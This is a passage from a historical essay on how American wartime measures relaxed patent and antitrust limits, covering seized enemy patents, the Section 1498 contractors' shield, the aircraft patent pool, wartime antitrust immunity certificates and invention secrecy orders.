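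The Custodian also tried to stop large companies from using the free licences to strengthen their monopolies. A company that owned the basic patent on a machine could take a free licence for a German improvement to it, while smaller competitors could not use the improvement without the basic patent. Early licences therefore required companies to share related patents in return. Many companies refused to sign because they feared having to open all their patents to everyone. The office dropped the condition, and no such sharing ever took place.

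The Custodian also seized patents from people in countries that Germany had occupied, who were not enemies. Sargeant and Creamer defend this as protection, since these owners could not manage their American patents and the occupiers might have forced them to sign the patents away. At first the Custodian planned to license these patents without royalties until six months after the war. German and Japanese owners had no government in a position to object, but some governments-in-exile objected that the plan was discriminatory, and the office agreed to charge royalties, except for urgent war production and synthetic rubber.

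Some American companies also lost patents, though through antitrust law. In 1942 the government sued Bendix Aviation, alleging that its agreements with foreign instrument makers, including the German company Siemens, restricted trade. Bendix denied the charges and settled. The consent decree in *United States and Alien Property Custodian v. Bendix Aviation Corporation* (1946) transferred about 136 patents to the Custodian for royalty-free licensing and ordered Bendix to license 144 more at reasonable royalties. Bendix, like any other applicant, could get free licences to the patents it had given up. The government could refuse licences to German and Japanese companies.

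This time Congress decided, in the War Claims Act of 1948, that the United States would neither return seized German and Japanese property nor pay for it. The act used the proceeds to compensate Americans who had suffered in the war, such as former prisoners. In 2009 the U.S. Code still contained the section on keeping the property, along with later sections that gave up the government's title to seized copyrights and trademarks. The decision mattered less each year for patents, because they would all expire and anyone, including the former owners, could then use the inventions freely.

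### How contractors got their shield

The other measure began as an attempt to help patent owners. In 1894 the Supreme Court held that sovereign immunity covered patent infringement, so an inventor whose work the government used without permission could go unpaid. In 1910 Congress gave owners the right to sue for reasonable compensation in the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the United States.

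The 1910 act did not mention government contractors. After an earlier Supreme Court decision, the navy had assumed that contractors were protected too, and that patent owners would seek payment from the government instead. The Court rejected that view on 4 March 1918 in *Cramp & Sons Co. v. Curtis Turbine Co.* (1918). A shipbuilder had installed patented engines in navy vessels without the patent owner's consent. The Court held that the 1910 act gave the company no licence to do so, and that the owner could still recover damages and profits from it. The act was meant to compensate owners when officials used their inventions, not to let contractors use any patented design they liked and leave the government to pay.

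The navy objected within seven weeks. On 20 April its acting secretary, Franklin Roosevelt, wrote to the chairman of the Senate's naval committee that the decision had put the department in a difficult position. Manufacturers now faced lawsuits, royalties, punitive damages and injunctions that could stop production, and Roosevelt said they were "reluctant to take contracts". He asked Congress to add a remedy to the naval spending bill already before it.

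Congress amended the law on 1 July 1918, less than four months after the Court's decision. Under the amendment, the owner of a patent used "by or for the United States" could sue only the United States, in the Court of Claims, for "reasonable and entire compensation". The contractor was not liable, and the owner could no longer get an injunction against the work.

The navy's security claim was unusually specific. The navy identified a legal obstacle, explained how it affected production and asked for a change that dealt with it. It did so during a war, when a shipyard standing idle over a patent dispute could do real damage. This is a very strong example for supporters of the handicap view, particularly because patent owners were still supposed to be paid.

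### The price of a cargo beam

How much owners lost depends on what "entire compensation" means in practice. The leading early case concerned a beam for unloading ships. The old kind was fixed in place and had to withstand pulls from several angles, so it weighed about 3,300 pounds. Melchior Lenke designed one that swung to face the load and needed only about 1,300 pounds of metal. By January 1919 contractors had installed 810 of them for the government without his permission. Lenke complained to an army officer but received only letters in reply.

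The Richmond Screw Anchor Company later bought the patent and the right to claim for past infringement, and sued. The government argued that the company could not collect because an old statute against fraud made it illegal to transfer a claim against the United States. In *Richmond Screw Anchor Company v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court rejected this argument for beams supplied after the 1918 amendment. Before the amendment, owners could sell their claims against contractors, and the Court presumed that Congress meant to give them "the exact equivalent" of what it had taken away. The Court added that the amendment might otherwise be unconstitutional. The courts treated this patent owner, which was not an enemy, very differently from enemy owners.

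The figures in the case also show how much an owner can lose without the right to an injunction. Each beam saved 2,000 pounds of metal at 6.5 cents a pound, or $130. The Court of Claims had found that a fair licence fee was $20 a beam. If Lenke could have stopped the work, he might have demanded a good part of the $130, and perhaps more if a delay would have been costly. Under the 1918 amendment, an owner could expect a court to award something closer to $20, years later. The Supreme Court sent the case back without settling the sum, nine years after the last beam went up, to find out how many of the beams the amendment covered.

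The public therefore paid for the use of the patents, but probably less than a patent owner with an injunction could have demanded. Contractors gained the most certainty, since they no longer had to buy a licence or defend a lawsuit. How much of that saving they kept depended on the contract. A company bidding against others might have to pass it on to the government in a lower price, and the government could require a contractor to reimburse it for patent claims, as the navy had done in the shipbuilding case.

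### Section 1498 today

The 1918 amendment survives as Section 1498, which Congress extended to copyright in 1960. Copyright owners could then sue the United States, but could no longer sue its contractors for the same infringement. To be protected, a contractor must show that it used the patented invention or copyrighted work for the government, with the government's authorisation or consent. The owner's only remedy is then to sue the United States for money in the Court of Federal Claims.

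Neither condition mentions war or defence. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026), a newsletter by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives a recent example from space exploration. Two inventors with a patent on a small helicopter sued AeroVironment, which had worked on Ingenuity, the helicopter NASA flew on Mars. The inventors' company had developed the technology under military research contracts and had closed after the air force told them there would be no more work. The courts dismissed their suit because AeroVironment was a government subcontractor and the government had consented in advance to the use of any patented invention.

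Government contracts often include a standard clause giving that consent for patents. There is no equivalent clause for copyright, so a contractor usually has to show that an official directed the work in a way that implied consent. The newsletter also stresses that the shield covers only uses that the contract requires or the government has otherwise authorised, not a contractor's independent choice to use someone else's invention. An AI company with a federal contract could not assume that the shield protected everything it had copied to train its commercial models.

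According to the text on FindLaw, independent inventors, nonprofit organisations and companies with no more than 500 employees can recover reasonable legal costs in patent cases. A court can refuse to award these costs if the government's position was substantially justified, unless the case has been pending for more than ten years. Copyright owners can claim at least the minimum damages set by copyright law, but generally only for infringements in the three years before they sued.

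A change that Congress made in 1918 to speed up naval production now protects contractors working for any federal agency. It had no sunset clause, and nobody has to show an emergency to use it. This partly supports the escape view's claim that suspended limits stay suspended, although patent owners can still be paid.

### When the injury is not to a patent

A person injured by a contractor's product may get much less. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot sued the manufacturer after his son survived a crash at sea but drowned inside the aircraft. The escape hatch opened outwards, and the father argued that water pressure had held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a contractor is not liable under state law for a defective military design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications,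 the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court's justification in *Boyle* resembles the navy's in 1918. The Court reasoned that contractors would refuse the work or raise their prices if they had to pay damages for design choices that the government had approved. But judges created this defence without a statute, and the dissenting justices pointed out that Congress had declined to pass bills that would have protected contractors in this way.

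A contractor has to prove more under *Boyle* than under Section 1498, which lets a court dismiss the case without deciding whether anyone infringed the patent. But *Boyle* is harsher on the person suing. A patent owner who cannot sue a contractor because of Section 1498 can still seek money from the government. The pilot's father in *Boyle* could not, because the Supreme Court had long barred claims against the United States for injuries that arise from military service.

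## Patent pools and suspended antitrust enforcement

In early 1917, more than a year before Congress shielded contractors from patent suits, the navy had a similar problem with aeroplanes because any American company that built one risked a claim from the owner of the Wright brothers' patent. The government therefore pressed the manufacturers to license their patents to one another.

Patent pools normally raise antitrust concerns. Two companies with patents on competing methods can pool them, charge everyone a high royalty and split the money, which works much like fixing prices. The danger is smaller when the patents cover different parts of one machine, because a manufacturer needs all of them anyway. It is smaller still when the members charge each other nothing. In *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*, Bittlingmayer (1988) concludes that the aircraft pool was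 mostly of this less harmful kind, although the Justice Department eventually decided otherwise.

### The fight over the Wright patent

The Wrights kept their aeroplane level by twisting its wings. Their 1906 patent claimed any system that moved the outer edges of the wings in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss used hinged flaps instead, and by 1915 so did every other manufacturer. The Wrights sued Curtiss in 1909, arguing that their patent covered flaps too, and the courts agreed. Curtiss then hired W. Benton Crisp, who had defended Henry Ford in a similar patent case. On Crisp's advice, Curtiss made a small change to how his flaps worked, which forced the Wright company to start its lawsuit again.

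Orville Wright sold the company in 1915 to investors who wanted a return on the patent. In December 1916 their firm, Wright-Martin, asked the major manufacturers for 5% of the price of every aeroplane, with a minimum of $10,000 a year, according to *The Patent Pool*, a page of an online museum about the Wrights. For a company building ten aeroplanes a year, that minimum would have been $1,000 each. Bittlingmayer reports that Wright-Martin collected $1,000 an aeroplane from some manufacturers, and that the threat of lawsuits made some firms reluctant to take government contracts.

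The armed services expected to pay these royalties through higher prices. On 13 January 1917 Franklin Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, asked the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics to suggest a remedy. The committee, which Congress had created two years earlier to supervise scientific research, had no authority over the aircraft business. But the head of its executive committee, Charles Walcott, was an effective politician, and he advised President Wilson to secure the patents "by purchase or condemnation". Condemnation is compulsory purchase, which governments also use to take land for roads.

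The chairman of the House naval committee attached the condemnation power to a naval spending bill, the same method the navy would ask Congress to use for the contractors' shield a year later. The advisory committee then proposed a patent pool and suggested a royalty of 1.25%. Wright-Martin held out for more but gave way after Congress passed the condemnation measure. Wright-Martin and Curtiss's company agreed to join the pool in June 1917 and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars.

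The manufacturers formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association on 24 July 1917 to run the pool. Historians still dispute whether the patents had blocked production, but the government got its agreement without condemning any of them. Crisp, Curtiss's lawyer, wrote the terms. Members gave up their claims against each other for past infringement, which was valuable to Curtiss because it had already lost to the Wrights in court.

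### The fee on one aeroplane

Each member paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every aeroplane it built. Wright-Martin received $135 of the $200, Curtiss's company received $40, and the association kept $25 for expenses, buying patents and developing the industry. Wright-Martin's share would stop when its patent expired or it had collected $2 million, which would take 14,815 aeroplanes. Curtiss would then get $175 an aeroplane until it reached the same total or its own patent expired in 1933.

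For scale, *An Industry Worth Protecting?* (2022), a history of the association's postwar campaign against imports, records that Britain agreed in November 1916 to pay $7,675 for each Curtiss JN-4A training aircraft, including its engine. Because of the "air trust" controversy, the association halved its fee soon after it began.

| Terms | Charge on a $7,675 aeroplane | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|
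| Wright-Martin's demand, 1916 | $384 | 5% |
| The government's proposal, 1917 | $96 | 1.25% |
| The pool's first fee | $200 | 2.6% |
| The fee after the cut | $100 | 1.3% |

For this aeroplane, the flat fee worked out to almost exactly the rate the government had first proposed. It would have been a smaller percentage of the price of a more expensive aircraft, such as a large bomber.

The fee covered the two patents that had caused the trouble. Members could use nearly all the others, including future ones, for free. Companies have good reason to accept such terms when each expects to use many of its rivals' inventions. Bittlingmayer gives an example in which a patent owner who charges royalties captures three eighths of the value that other firms could get from its patents. Users keep another three eighths, and a quarter is lost because royalties discourage some use. In this example, a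 firm does better under free sharing if its rivals' patents are worth more than 60% as much to it as its own are to them.

A pool also reduces the amount of bargaining needed. The association soon had nine members. Without a pool, they would have needed 36 separate agreements to license one another, and 72 royalty schedules even if each had owned only one patent. Bittlingmayer compares a pool to the compulsory purchase of land, because both stop the last owner from holding out for more money.

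Wright-Martin held the patent that everyone else was using, so it had little to gain from free sharing. That is presumably why it resisted until Congress threatened condemnation, and why it received the largest share of the fee. Its royalty was therefore partly a payment to settle a dispute under pressure.

The agreement allowed royalties on a later patent only if the invention did something new, departed radically from earlier practice or had cost enough to justify payment. Three arbitrators decided each claim, with no appeal to a court. One came from the association and one from the member making the claim, and those two chose the third. Of 159 patents that members took to arbitration between 1929 and 1935, 51 earned a payment and 87 earned none. By 1933 members had paid $4.36 million in royalties, of which the Wright and Curtiss companies received $2 million each and everyone else shared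 the remaining $360,000.

### The "air trust"

Newspapers began attacking the "aircraft trust" within weeks of the association's founding. The attorney general cleared the association in October 1917, and three patent lawyers who advised the government thought the Wright and Curtiss royalties were justified. But the public was still angry about the $200 fee. The navy secretary again raised the possibility of condemnation, and the association halved the fee. In return, the war and navy departments promised to pay the lower royalty on aircraft they built themselves or ordered from companies outside the pool.

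A presidential commission led by former Supreme Court justice Charles Evans Hughes then cleared the association, as did a congressional committee in the 1920s. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a paper on the association's early politics, traces many of the accusations to inventors and manufacturers outside the pool. One of them, James Martin, brought an antitrust suit, which failed. In 1935 a federal aviation commission called the agreement "the very antithesis of monopoly" and said that cross-licensing benefited the government. The government was the industry's main customer, so it had its own reason to want cheap access to patents.

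No statute exempted the pool from antitrust law. It survived because successive officials concluded that it was lawful, so it may be wrong to say that enforcement was suspended. The war changed the bargaining more clearly than it changed the law. Officials who might otherwise have been suspicious of an agreement among nearly all the leading manufacturers had asked for this one themselves.

Members could still use their patents against outsiders. After the armistice, British sellers tried to unload thousands of surplus warplanes on the American market. The association asked Congress for protection, arguing that national defence required a strong aircraft industry, but the bill became caught up in disputes over tariffs and wartime corruption. *An Industry Worth Protecting?* concludes that the Wright patent kept the foreign aircraft out instead. The government had wanted to neutralise that patent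 in 1917 because it hindered the supply of aeroplanes, but a few years later the patent was limiting supply again, now to the benefit of the pool's members.

After July 1918, Section 1498 allowed manufacturers to use any patent on government work, whether or not they belonged to the association. Members kept the agreement after that wartime need disappeared, and revised it substantially in 1928. When the Curtiss patent expired in 1933, they reduced their payments to a quarter of one per cent, enough to cover the association's costs, and in 1935 they cut them to an eighth of one per cent. By then the agreement covered 750 patents, up from 130 in 1917.

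### The suit of 1972

On 29 March 1972 the government sued to dissolve the association it had helped to create. The complaint, U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Manufacturers Aircraft Association, Inc* (1972), made two main allegations, the first being that members had stopped competing to invent. A company that spends heavily on a better wing gains less from it if every rival can use the design, especially when arbitrators rather than buyers decide what it is worth.

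The second allegation concerned inventors who did not make aircraft. Members had agreed not to acquire patent rights in any way that would prevent other members from getting the same terms. If an independent inventor offered a new control system to Boeing, Boeing could not buy it exclusively and so had little reason to outbid Lockheed. The eight largest aircraft companies all belonged to the association, and in 1966 they had done 88% of the industry's work by value. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release (1972) named twenty companies as defendants alongside the association.

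Bittlingmayer doubts that the pool suppressed much invention. Douglas's share of the American airlines' passenger fleet rose from zero in 1932 to 93.4% in 1944, then fell to 26.8% by 1965, which suggests that manufacturers were competing. Between 1968 and 1972, the pool added only 121 (7.8%) of the 1,548 new patents that the patent office classed as aerospace. The agreement had never covered engines or instruments, and members could still compete on price and design. Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, finds little evidence that patents strongly influenced the pace of innovation in the industry.

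These facts are better evidence against a general cartel than against the department's narrower complaint. Changing market shares show that the companies competed for customers, but not how much more research they would have done without the pool. A low patent count could be a result of the pool, since members had less reason to patent what they had to share. Bittlingmayer also accepts that the pooled patents might have been the valuable ones in some fields. In a 1973 speech, the antitrust lawyer Donald Baker described the agreement as a kind of insurance against "being out innovated by others".

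The court did not have to choose between these accounts, because the companies settled. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York entered the consent decree in *United States of America v. Manufacturers Aircraft Association, Inc* (1975) on 12 November 1975. The decree closed the association and cancelled the agreement, 57 years after the end of the war that had led to it. The 1917 clearance did not bind later prosecutors, but they took decades to reach a different conclusion.

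### Synthetic rubber

In the Second World War the government again encouraged rivals to share patents. Japan's advance through South-East Asia threatened most of America's natural rubber. In December 1941 Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four big tyre companies, Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and United States Rubber, agreed to share patents and technical information on synthetic rubber. A federal agency, the Rubber Reserve Company, sponsored the agreement. This time the government also paid for the factories, which private companies ran.

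Standard Oil owed its position in synthetic rubber partly to its dealings with the German chemical company I.G. Farben. The Justice Department regarded such dealings as a threat to war production. In 1942 Hamilton, then in charge of the department's antitrust work on national defence, described the usual pattern of these deals in *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency*. The American company took the American market, a British company took the British Empire, and the German one took Germany and South America. Each could then restrict production and raise prices at home.

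The Justice Department filed its case against Standard Oil on 25 March 1942 and settled it the same day. The consent decree opened the company's synthetic rubber patents to other manufacturers without royalties during the war. Antitrust enforcement and the sharing agreement both made it easier for more companies to produce rubber.

Hamilton thought this was generally true. Antitrust investigators had found agreements holding back the production of magnesium, military optical instruments and other war supplies. He also quoted a 1940 article from *The Economist* on Britain, where the government had given established industrial groups official power over production. In tanks and aircraft, the magazine wrote, these groups "have failed to produce the goods", and the government had to bring in outsiders. Hamilton was defending his own division, and one magazine article is thin evidence about a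 whole economy. Still, his argument that a limit on cartels can speed up production is a serious problem for the handicap view, which tends to assume that relaxing a legal limit frees production.

The government kept its rubber plants for a decade after the war. In 1955 it sold most of them to private companies, including Standard Oil and the tyre companies. Unlike the aircraft association, the rubber programme had a public owner that had to decide when to give up control. Companies that had learned to run the plants during the war were in a strong position to buy them.

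### Permission in advance

Companies working on war production often needed to discuss output, materials and orders with their competitors, which could look like a conspiracy. In April 1941, eight months before the United States entered the war, Attorney General Robert Jackson set out rules for such cooperation in letters to two defence agencies.

Industry committees could collect information and give advice, but could not set policy or pressure anyone. A public agency had to decide what it wanted and ask each company directly. The Justice Department would review the general plan, and the agency's lawyers would approve each written request under it. If companies then acted in good faith, the department would not prosecute. The department could still seek an injunction against any practice that harmed the public and continued after a warning.

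Agencies used the procedure to save tin and cork, reduce car production and get aircraft companies to license certain patents to one another. Later that year the department extended it to small firms that wanted to combine their workshops and bid for contracts they could not fill alone. Small firms had good reason to combine, because 56 corporations held about three quarters of defence contracts by value. Groups formed in Toledo, Ypsilanti and elsewhere, and household washing machine makers arranged to convert their factories to war production.

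These rules limited what companies could use the emergency to justify. The government had to make the request. An official from the War Production Board, which ran industrial mobilisation from 1942, chaired the meetings and kept minutes.

### The cases that waited

Jackson's letters covered new conduct that an agency had requested. They did not help companies already facing antitrust cases, whose executives and engineers might have to spend months preparing for trial. On 20 March 1942, the attorney general, the secretaries of war and the navy, and Thurman Arnold, the head of the Antitrust Division, sent President Roosevelt a plan for those cases.

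Officials would examine every current and future federal antitrust investigation or suit. If the Justice Department and the relevant military secretary agreed that a case would not seriously interfere with the war, it would go ahead. If they disagreed, the secretary could have it postponed by stating in a letter that it would interfere. The attorney general could appeal to the president but otherwise had to accept the postponement. The plan excluded cases of actual fraud against the government, and every decision was to be published.

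Roosevelt accepted the plan the same day in *Statement Approving the Suspension of Anti-Trust Proceedings During the War*. He wrote that if antitrust cases were slowing production substantially, "the war effort must come first and everything else must wait," and that the country's antitrust laws would become "quite academic" if it lost. But he insisted that officials study each case, and that nobody use the war to avoid a just penalty. A general claim that business was busy with defence work would not be enough to suspend a case.

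In the terms of securitization theory, the prosecutor was the audience, but this plan required prosecutors to give way even if they were not persuaded. The military secretaries were responsible for getting weapons built, and leaving a cartel alone did them no harm, so they had good reason to favour delay when in doubt. The right of appeal to the president offered some protection, but an attorney general would probably have used it sparingly during a war.

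The president's letter became public just after the Standard Oil settlement. TIME's *U.S. At War* reported that Roosevelt had waited until Arnold "had finished flogging Standard Oil" before making a concession to business. The timing suggests that the government did not want its best-known case to be the first it postponed.

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a case, so a long enough postponement can create immunity without anyone deciding to grant it. The March plan therefore included a request for Congress to suspend the deadline. On 10 October 1942, Congress suspended the limitation periods for antitrust violations until 30 June 1945, according to the text of the law on govinfo. It later extended the suspension to 30 June 1946, according to the catalogue entry for *Public law 87-151, 79th Congress*.

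If prosecutors had three years to charge a company and two had passed when the 1942 act took effect, the last year would not begin until the summer of 1946, so the department could wait until 1947 to bring charges. The act applied only to violations that were still open to legal action when it passed.

### Immunity certificates

Congress had also created a real immunity from antitrust law. Section 12, the last section of a June 1942 act, let the chairman of the War Production Board grant it to companies of any size. The act's main purpose was to bring small businesses into war production, and much of it set up a corporation with $150 million to lend to small manufacturers and help them get contracts.

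The chairman first had to consult the attorney general but did not need his consent. He then certified in writing that an action was "requisite to the prosecution of the war". If a company took that action at the chairman's written request or with his written approval, nobody could start a prosecution or civil action over it under the antitrust laws or the Federal Trade Commission Act. The text on govinfo makes no exception for suits by competitors or customers.

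The attorney general had to publish each certificate and to report to Congress at least every 120 days. But he published the details of the plan behind a certificate only when he thought that was in the public interest. A competitor might therefore know that a certificate existed without learning exactly what its rivals had agreed to do.

Section 12 was set to expire six months after the war, or earlier if Congress or the president chose. Congress repealed it on 25 July 1947 and let existing certificates run for up to six more months, according to a note in the U.S. Code (2011). Under the 1942 text, companies could not be sued after expiry for what they had done while the section protected them. The chairman could withdraw a certificate at any time, but this also affected only future conduct.

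### Ending a claim and preserving it

If three steel companies had divided up their customers in 1943, their legal risk would have depended on what approval they had. With the chairman's request and a certificate, no one could ever have sued them for it under the antitrust laws. With only the kind of assurance Jackson gave in 1941, they would have been safe from federal prosecution while they kept to the request, but the government could still have sought an injunction, and an overcharged customer could still have tried to recover the money. If they had acted without any approval and the government had merely postponed its case, they could have faced the full case after the war.

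These differences are reasonable up to a point. A company that does what the government asks in wartime should not have to worry that a later government will prosecute it, and without some assurance it might refuse. A company that formed a cartel before the war was not acting at the government's request, so it needs at most a postponement that keeps its engineers out of court until the war ends. The immunity that AI companies sought in 2026 for working together raises the same question of whether officials have asked for the specific conduct and will supervise it.

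A company with a certificate faces no further antitrust risk for the conduct the certificate covers. Officials therefore lose the leverage that, according to the control view, a postponed case gives them. The 1942 procedure made that leverage somewhat harder to abuse by requiring the government to announce its decisions.

Suspending the statute of limitations protects the government's right to bring a deferred antitrust case, but it does not preserve the evidence or the market as it was. Witnesses forget things, companies lose documents, and a customer driven out of business in 1943 gains little from a judgment ten years later. A patent may also expire before a court can order its owner to share it.

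Some of the large cases that the government began before the war reached judgment after it. Hamilton's list includes the August 1940 indictment of General Electric over tungsten carbide, a very hard material used in machine tools. A federal court convicted the company in 1948. The government filed a separate complaint over light bulbs in January 1941. Corning Glass Works, another defendant, settled in March 1946, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *United States v. General Electric Co* (1953) set the final terms more than twelve years after the complaint. General Electric had to make its existing lamp patents free for anyone to use, but it had kept control of them throughout the war and for eight years after it. The war did not cause all of that delay, since big antitrust cases are slow in peacetime too.

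## Secrecy orders on inventions

A secrecy order makes an invention harder for companies to use, whereas patent pools and the contractors' shield made it easier. While the order lasts, the inventor can neither describe the invention nor patent it, so the invention is hard to sell and the inventor cannot stop rivals who arrive at the same idea. Outsiders can rarely judge whether the government had good reason for an order, because they cannot see what it has hidden.

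### The laws of 1917 and 1940

Congress first authorised secrecy orders on inventions in October 1917. The Commissioner of Patents could keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence, help the enemy or endanger the war effort. The Commissioner could issue an order only while the United States was at war and could withhold the patent only until the war ended. An inventor who obeyed the order and offered the invention to the government could sue for payment if the government used it, but only after receiving a patent.

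On 1 July 1940, soon after the fall of France and 17 months before the United States entered the war, Congress revived the power without either limit. The new law did not require a war, and the Commissioner could withhold a patent for as long as he thought the national interest called for it. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) compares the texts of the two laws. In 1942 Congress extended the 1940 law for the rest of the war.

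At first, an inventor who disclosed a secret invention could lose only the patent rights. A year later, Congress added up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), an economic study of the wartime programme. Congress also barred Americans from applying for foreign patents without permission, because an inventor could otherwise have filed abroad before a secrecy order arrived. Some companies stood to lose foreign rights if they complied. National Cash Register, for example, had to pursue an application to keep its British rights in one invention, but the American order forbade it.

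### One agency to impose an order, four to lift it

An application first went to one of the patent office's 65 examining divisions. If the chief examiner there thought it had to do with national defence, he sent it to a new internal office, later called the War Division. Technical staff from four agencies then read it. They came from the military, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War and the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the government's wartime research.

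As soon as one of the four recommended secrecy, the patent office issued the order and stopped examining the application. A standard letter told the applicant not to disclose the invention, listed the penalties and suggested offering the invention to the government. It offered no means of appeal. A surviving U.S. Patent Office notice for a cryptograph, a device for enciphering messages, told the inventor to sign and return a receipt.

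All four agencies had to agree before an order could be lifted, and getting their agreement could take two to six months. An official who released an invention too early might help the enemy, but would probably face no consequences for keeping it secret too long. Gross quotes an official of the time on the "natural tendency" to "play it safe".

Gross found about 19,000 applications that the reviewers had considered and decided not to restrict. A reviewer at the War Production Board said he asked whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether the enemy could use the information. The patent office still issued orders on about one application in 25 during the war, and on roughly a quarter to a third of those in computing and communications, the category that included radar.

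Secrecy about radar extended well beyond patents. In July 1943 the American and British military chiefs agreed to stop all public discussion of it, and army censors had orders to cut even previously published information about radar from press material. The army and navy's patent board drafted a request to see every application that mentioned radar, including those it had already cleared. Yet Germany already knew some of what the Allies were hiding from their own public. The basic idea had appeared in a German patent in 1904, and by May 1943 German engineers had taken apart and rebuilt a captured British set.

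Other inventions were worth keeping secret, including a coating that made objects hard for radar to detect. Otto Halpern developed it while working as a physicist on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In October 1945 a government reviewer recommended keeping Halpern's patent applications secret because Germany had tried to make something similar and fallen well short, and because they had no immediate commercial value. The secrecy order lasted until 1959, when Halpern settled a lawsuit against the government for $305,000.

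### The release of November 1945

Army records list 11,182 secrecy orders issued up to 14 June 1945. The House committee put the number still in force that month at 8,152, which suggests that the agencies had lifted about 3,000 by then.

On 30 August 1945, with the fighting over, the new Commissioner of Patents, Casper Ooms, met with the agencies to speed up the removal of the remaining secrecy orders. Military officials worried about some of the inventions. The attendees agreed that the agencies would have 90 days to list the inventions they wanted to keep secret, and that every other order would end on 30 November. By the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained, mostly on nuclear inventions.

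This General Rescinding Order worked because it ended each secrecy order unless an agency asked to keep it. Until then, a secrecy order had continued unless four agencies agreed to end it. Officials now had a deadline, although they had no new evidence about most of the inventions.

The release ended most of the orders, but the wartime law that authorized them stayed in force until 1952, and the government kept using it. By the middle of 1951, the number of orders had climbed back to 3,435.

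### The Invention Secrecy Act

In 1951 the wartime law was about to lapse because the United States had signed a peace treaty with Japan and expected one with Germany. Senator Patrick McCarran, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, told his colleagues that they needed a permanent replacement to keep sensitive patents secret. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which became law in February 1952, made the power to impose secrecy orders available in peacetime and has no sunset clause.

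The act gave inventors some protections they had lacked during the war. Each order now lasts at most a year, and the agency that requested it can renew it only by deciding that the national interest still requires secrecy. Inventors can appeal an order to the Secretary of Commerce. They can also claim compensation for damage caused by the order itself, not just for the government's use of the invention, and they no longer have to offer the invention to the government first.

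During a declared national emergency, secrecy orders do not need annual renewal. Orders already in force, and any the patent office issues during the emergency, continue until six months after it ends. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950 because of the Korean War, and it was still in effect in the 1970s. An order issued in March 1955 would normally have needed its first renewal in March 1956, but under Truman's emergency it could run until March 1979 without further review.

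Congress ended the old emergencies in 1976 through a general law that was not specifically about patents. The House committee pointed out how odd it was that Congress had limited the power in wartime but officials now assumed it was permanent in peacetime. It found that Congress had never explained why peacetime secrecy was necessary.

For twenty years the number of orders had stayed between 4,100 and 5,100. In 1980, the first full calendar year without an emergency or a war to prolong them, the number fell to about 3,500, apparently the lowest since the summer of 1951. Agencies may simply have requested fewer new orders, but having to justify the old ones probably made some difference. In its history of the programme, the committee found only two occasions when anyone had forced the defence agencies to reassess their outstanding orders: the release of 1945 and the end of Truman's emergency.

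A secrecy order could outlast its justification. In 1963 the patent office issued one on radar-absorbing tiles that the Conductron Corporation made for the F-111 aircraft. In June 1970 Conductron complained that it could not tell most engineers, in government or industry, that the material existed. The air force declassified the tiles that September, partly because technology had advanced, but the secrecy order remained until February 1975.

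The legal test gives officials wide discretion. If the head of an agency, or a subordinate to whom he has delegated the decision, believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the patent office must issue a secrecy order. In 1950 a navy lawyer testified that a patent application for the navy's wartime hull paint would deserve secrecy, because it would reveal how to make a coating that let ships stay at sea for 18 months. Years later the navy developed a paint that could keep hulls clean for up to five years. It advertised the new paint commercially, licensed it to 24 companies, and never sought a secrecy order on any of the three patents.

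Appeals have been of little help to inventors. Patent office rules required an inventor to petition the agency that wanted the order before appealing to the Secretary of Commerce. As of 1980, no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

### What inventors recovered

The military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders by 1980. Since 1945, inventors had filed 29 claims for compensation with the Defense Department. The department had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. One inventor obtained a special act of Congress, and the remaining claims were still pending or in court. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

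One reason was a disagreement over what counts as a loss. The defence agencies held that a secrecy order does no damage when the military is the only possible customer for an invention and does not buy it. The inventor has trouble proving that other customers exist, since the order prevents anyone from looking for them. Claims under Section 1498 at least start from the government's use of an invention, which a court can measure, whereas an inventor under a secrecy order has to prove the value of sales that never took place.

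Large companies did better. International Telephone and Telegraph, whose radar patent application was kept secret from 1941 to 1945, accepted $1 million in 1961 for past claims and a licence worth up to $2.9 million more over twelve years. General Electric settled a similar case in 1977 for $400,000, plus $875,000 for future use. Both settlements also covered the government's use of the inventions, and army lawyers said secrecy often accounted for only a small part of such settlements.

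A delay could even help a large company. A patent then lasted 17 years from the day it was granted, so a later grant meant a later expiry. International Telephone and Telegraph's patent, first filed by 1941, was granted in 1957 and could run until 1974, when radar was a far bigger business. This effect appears in the military board's records, and the committee thought it helped explain why companies accepted the system. Smaller firms without government customers had less to gain, and Gross finds they were the most likely to stop patenting in the affected fields.

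### Two cryptographic inventions

Most of these disputes stayed out of the news, but two made the news in 1978 because the inventors worked outside the defence industry and objected publicly. Both inventions concerned cryptography, the design of codes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had until then had little civilian competition in this field.

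In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, who taught computer science there. Six months later the patent office sent a secrecy order. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the order threatened Davida with prison and a fine for telling anyone but federal agents how the device worked, but gave no reason, end date or indication of how to appeal.

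Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had built a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios. It cost about $100, much less than competing devices. Time reported that the inventors had declined the NSA's offers of research contracts and then consulting work before the order came.

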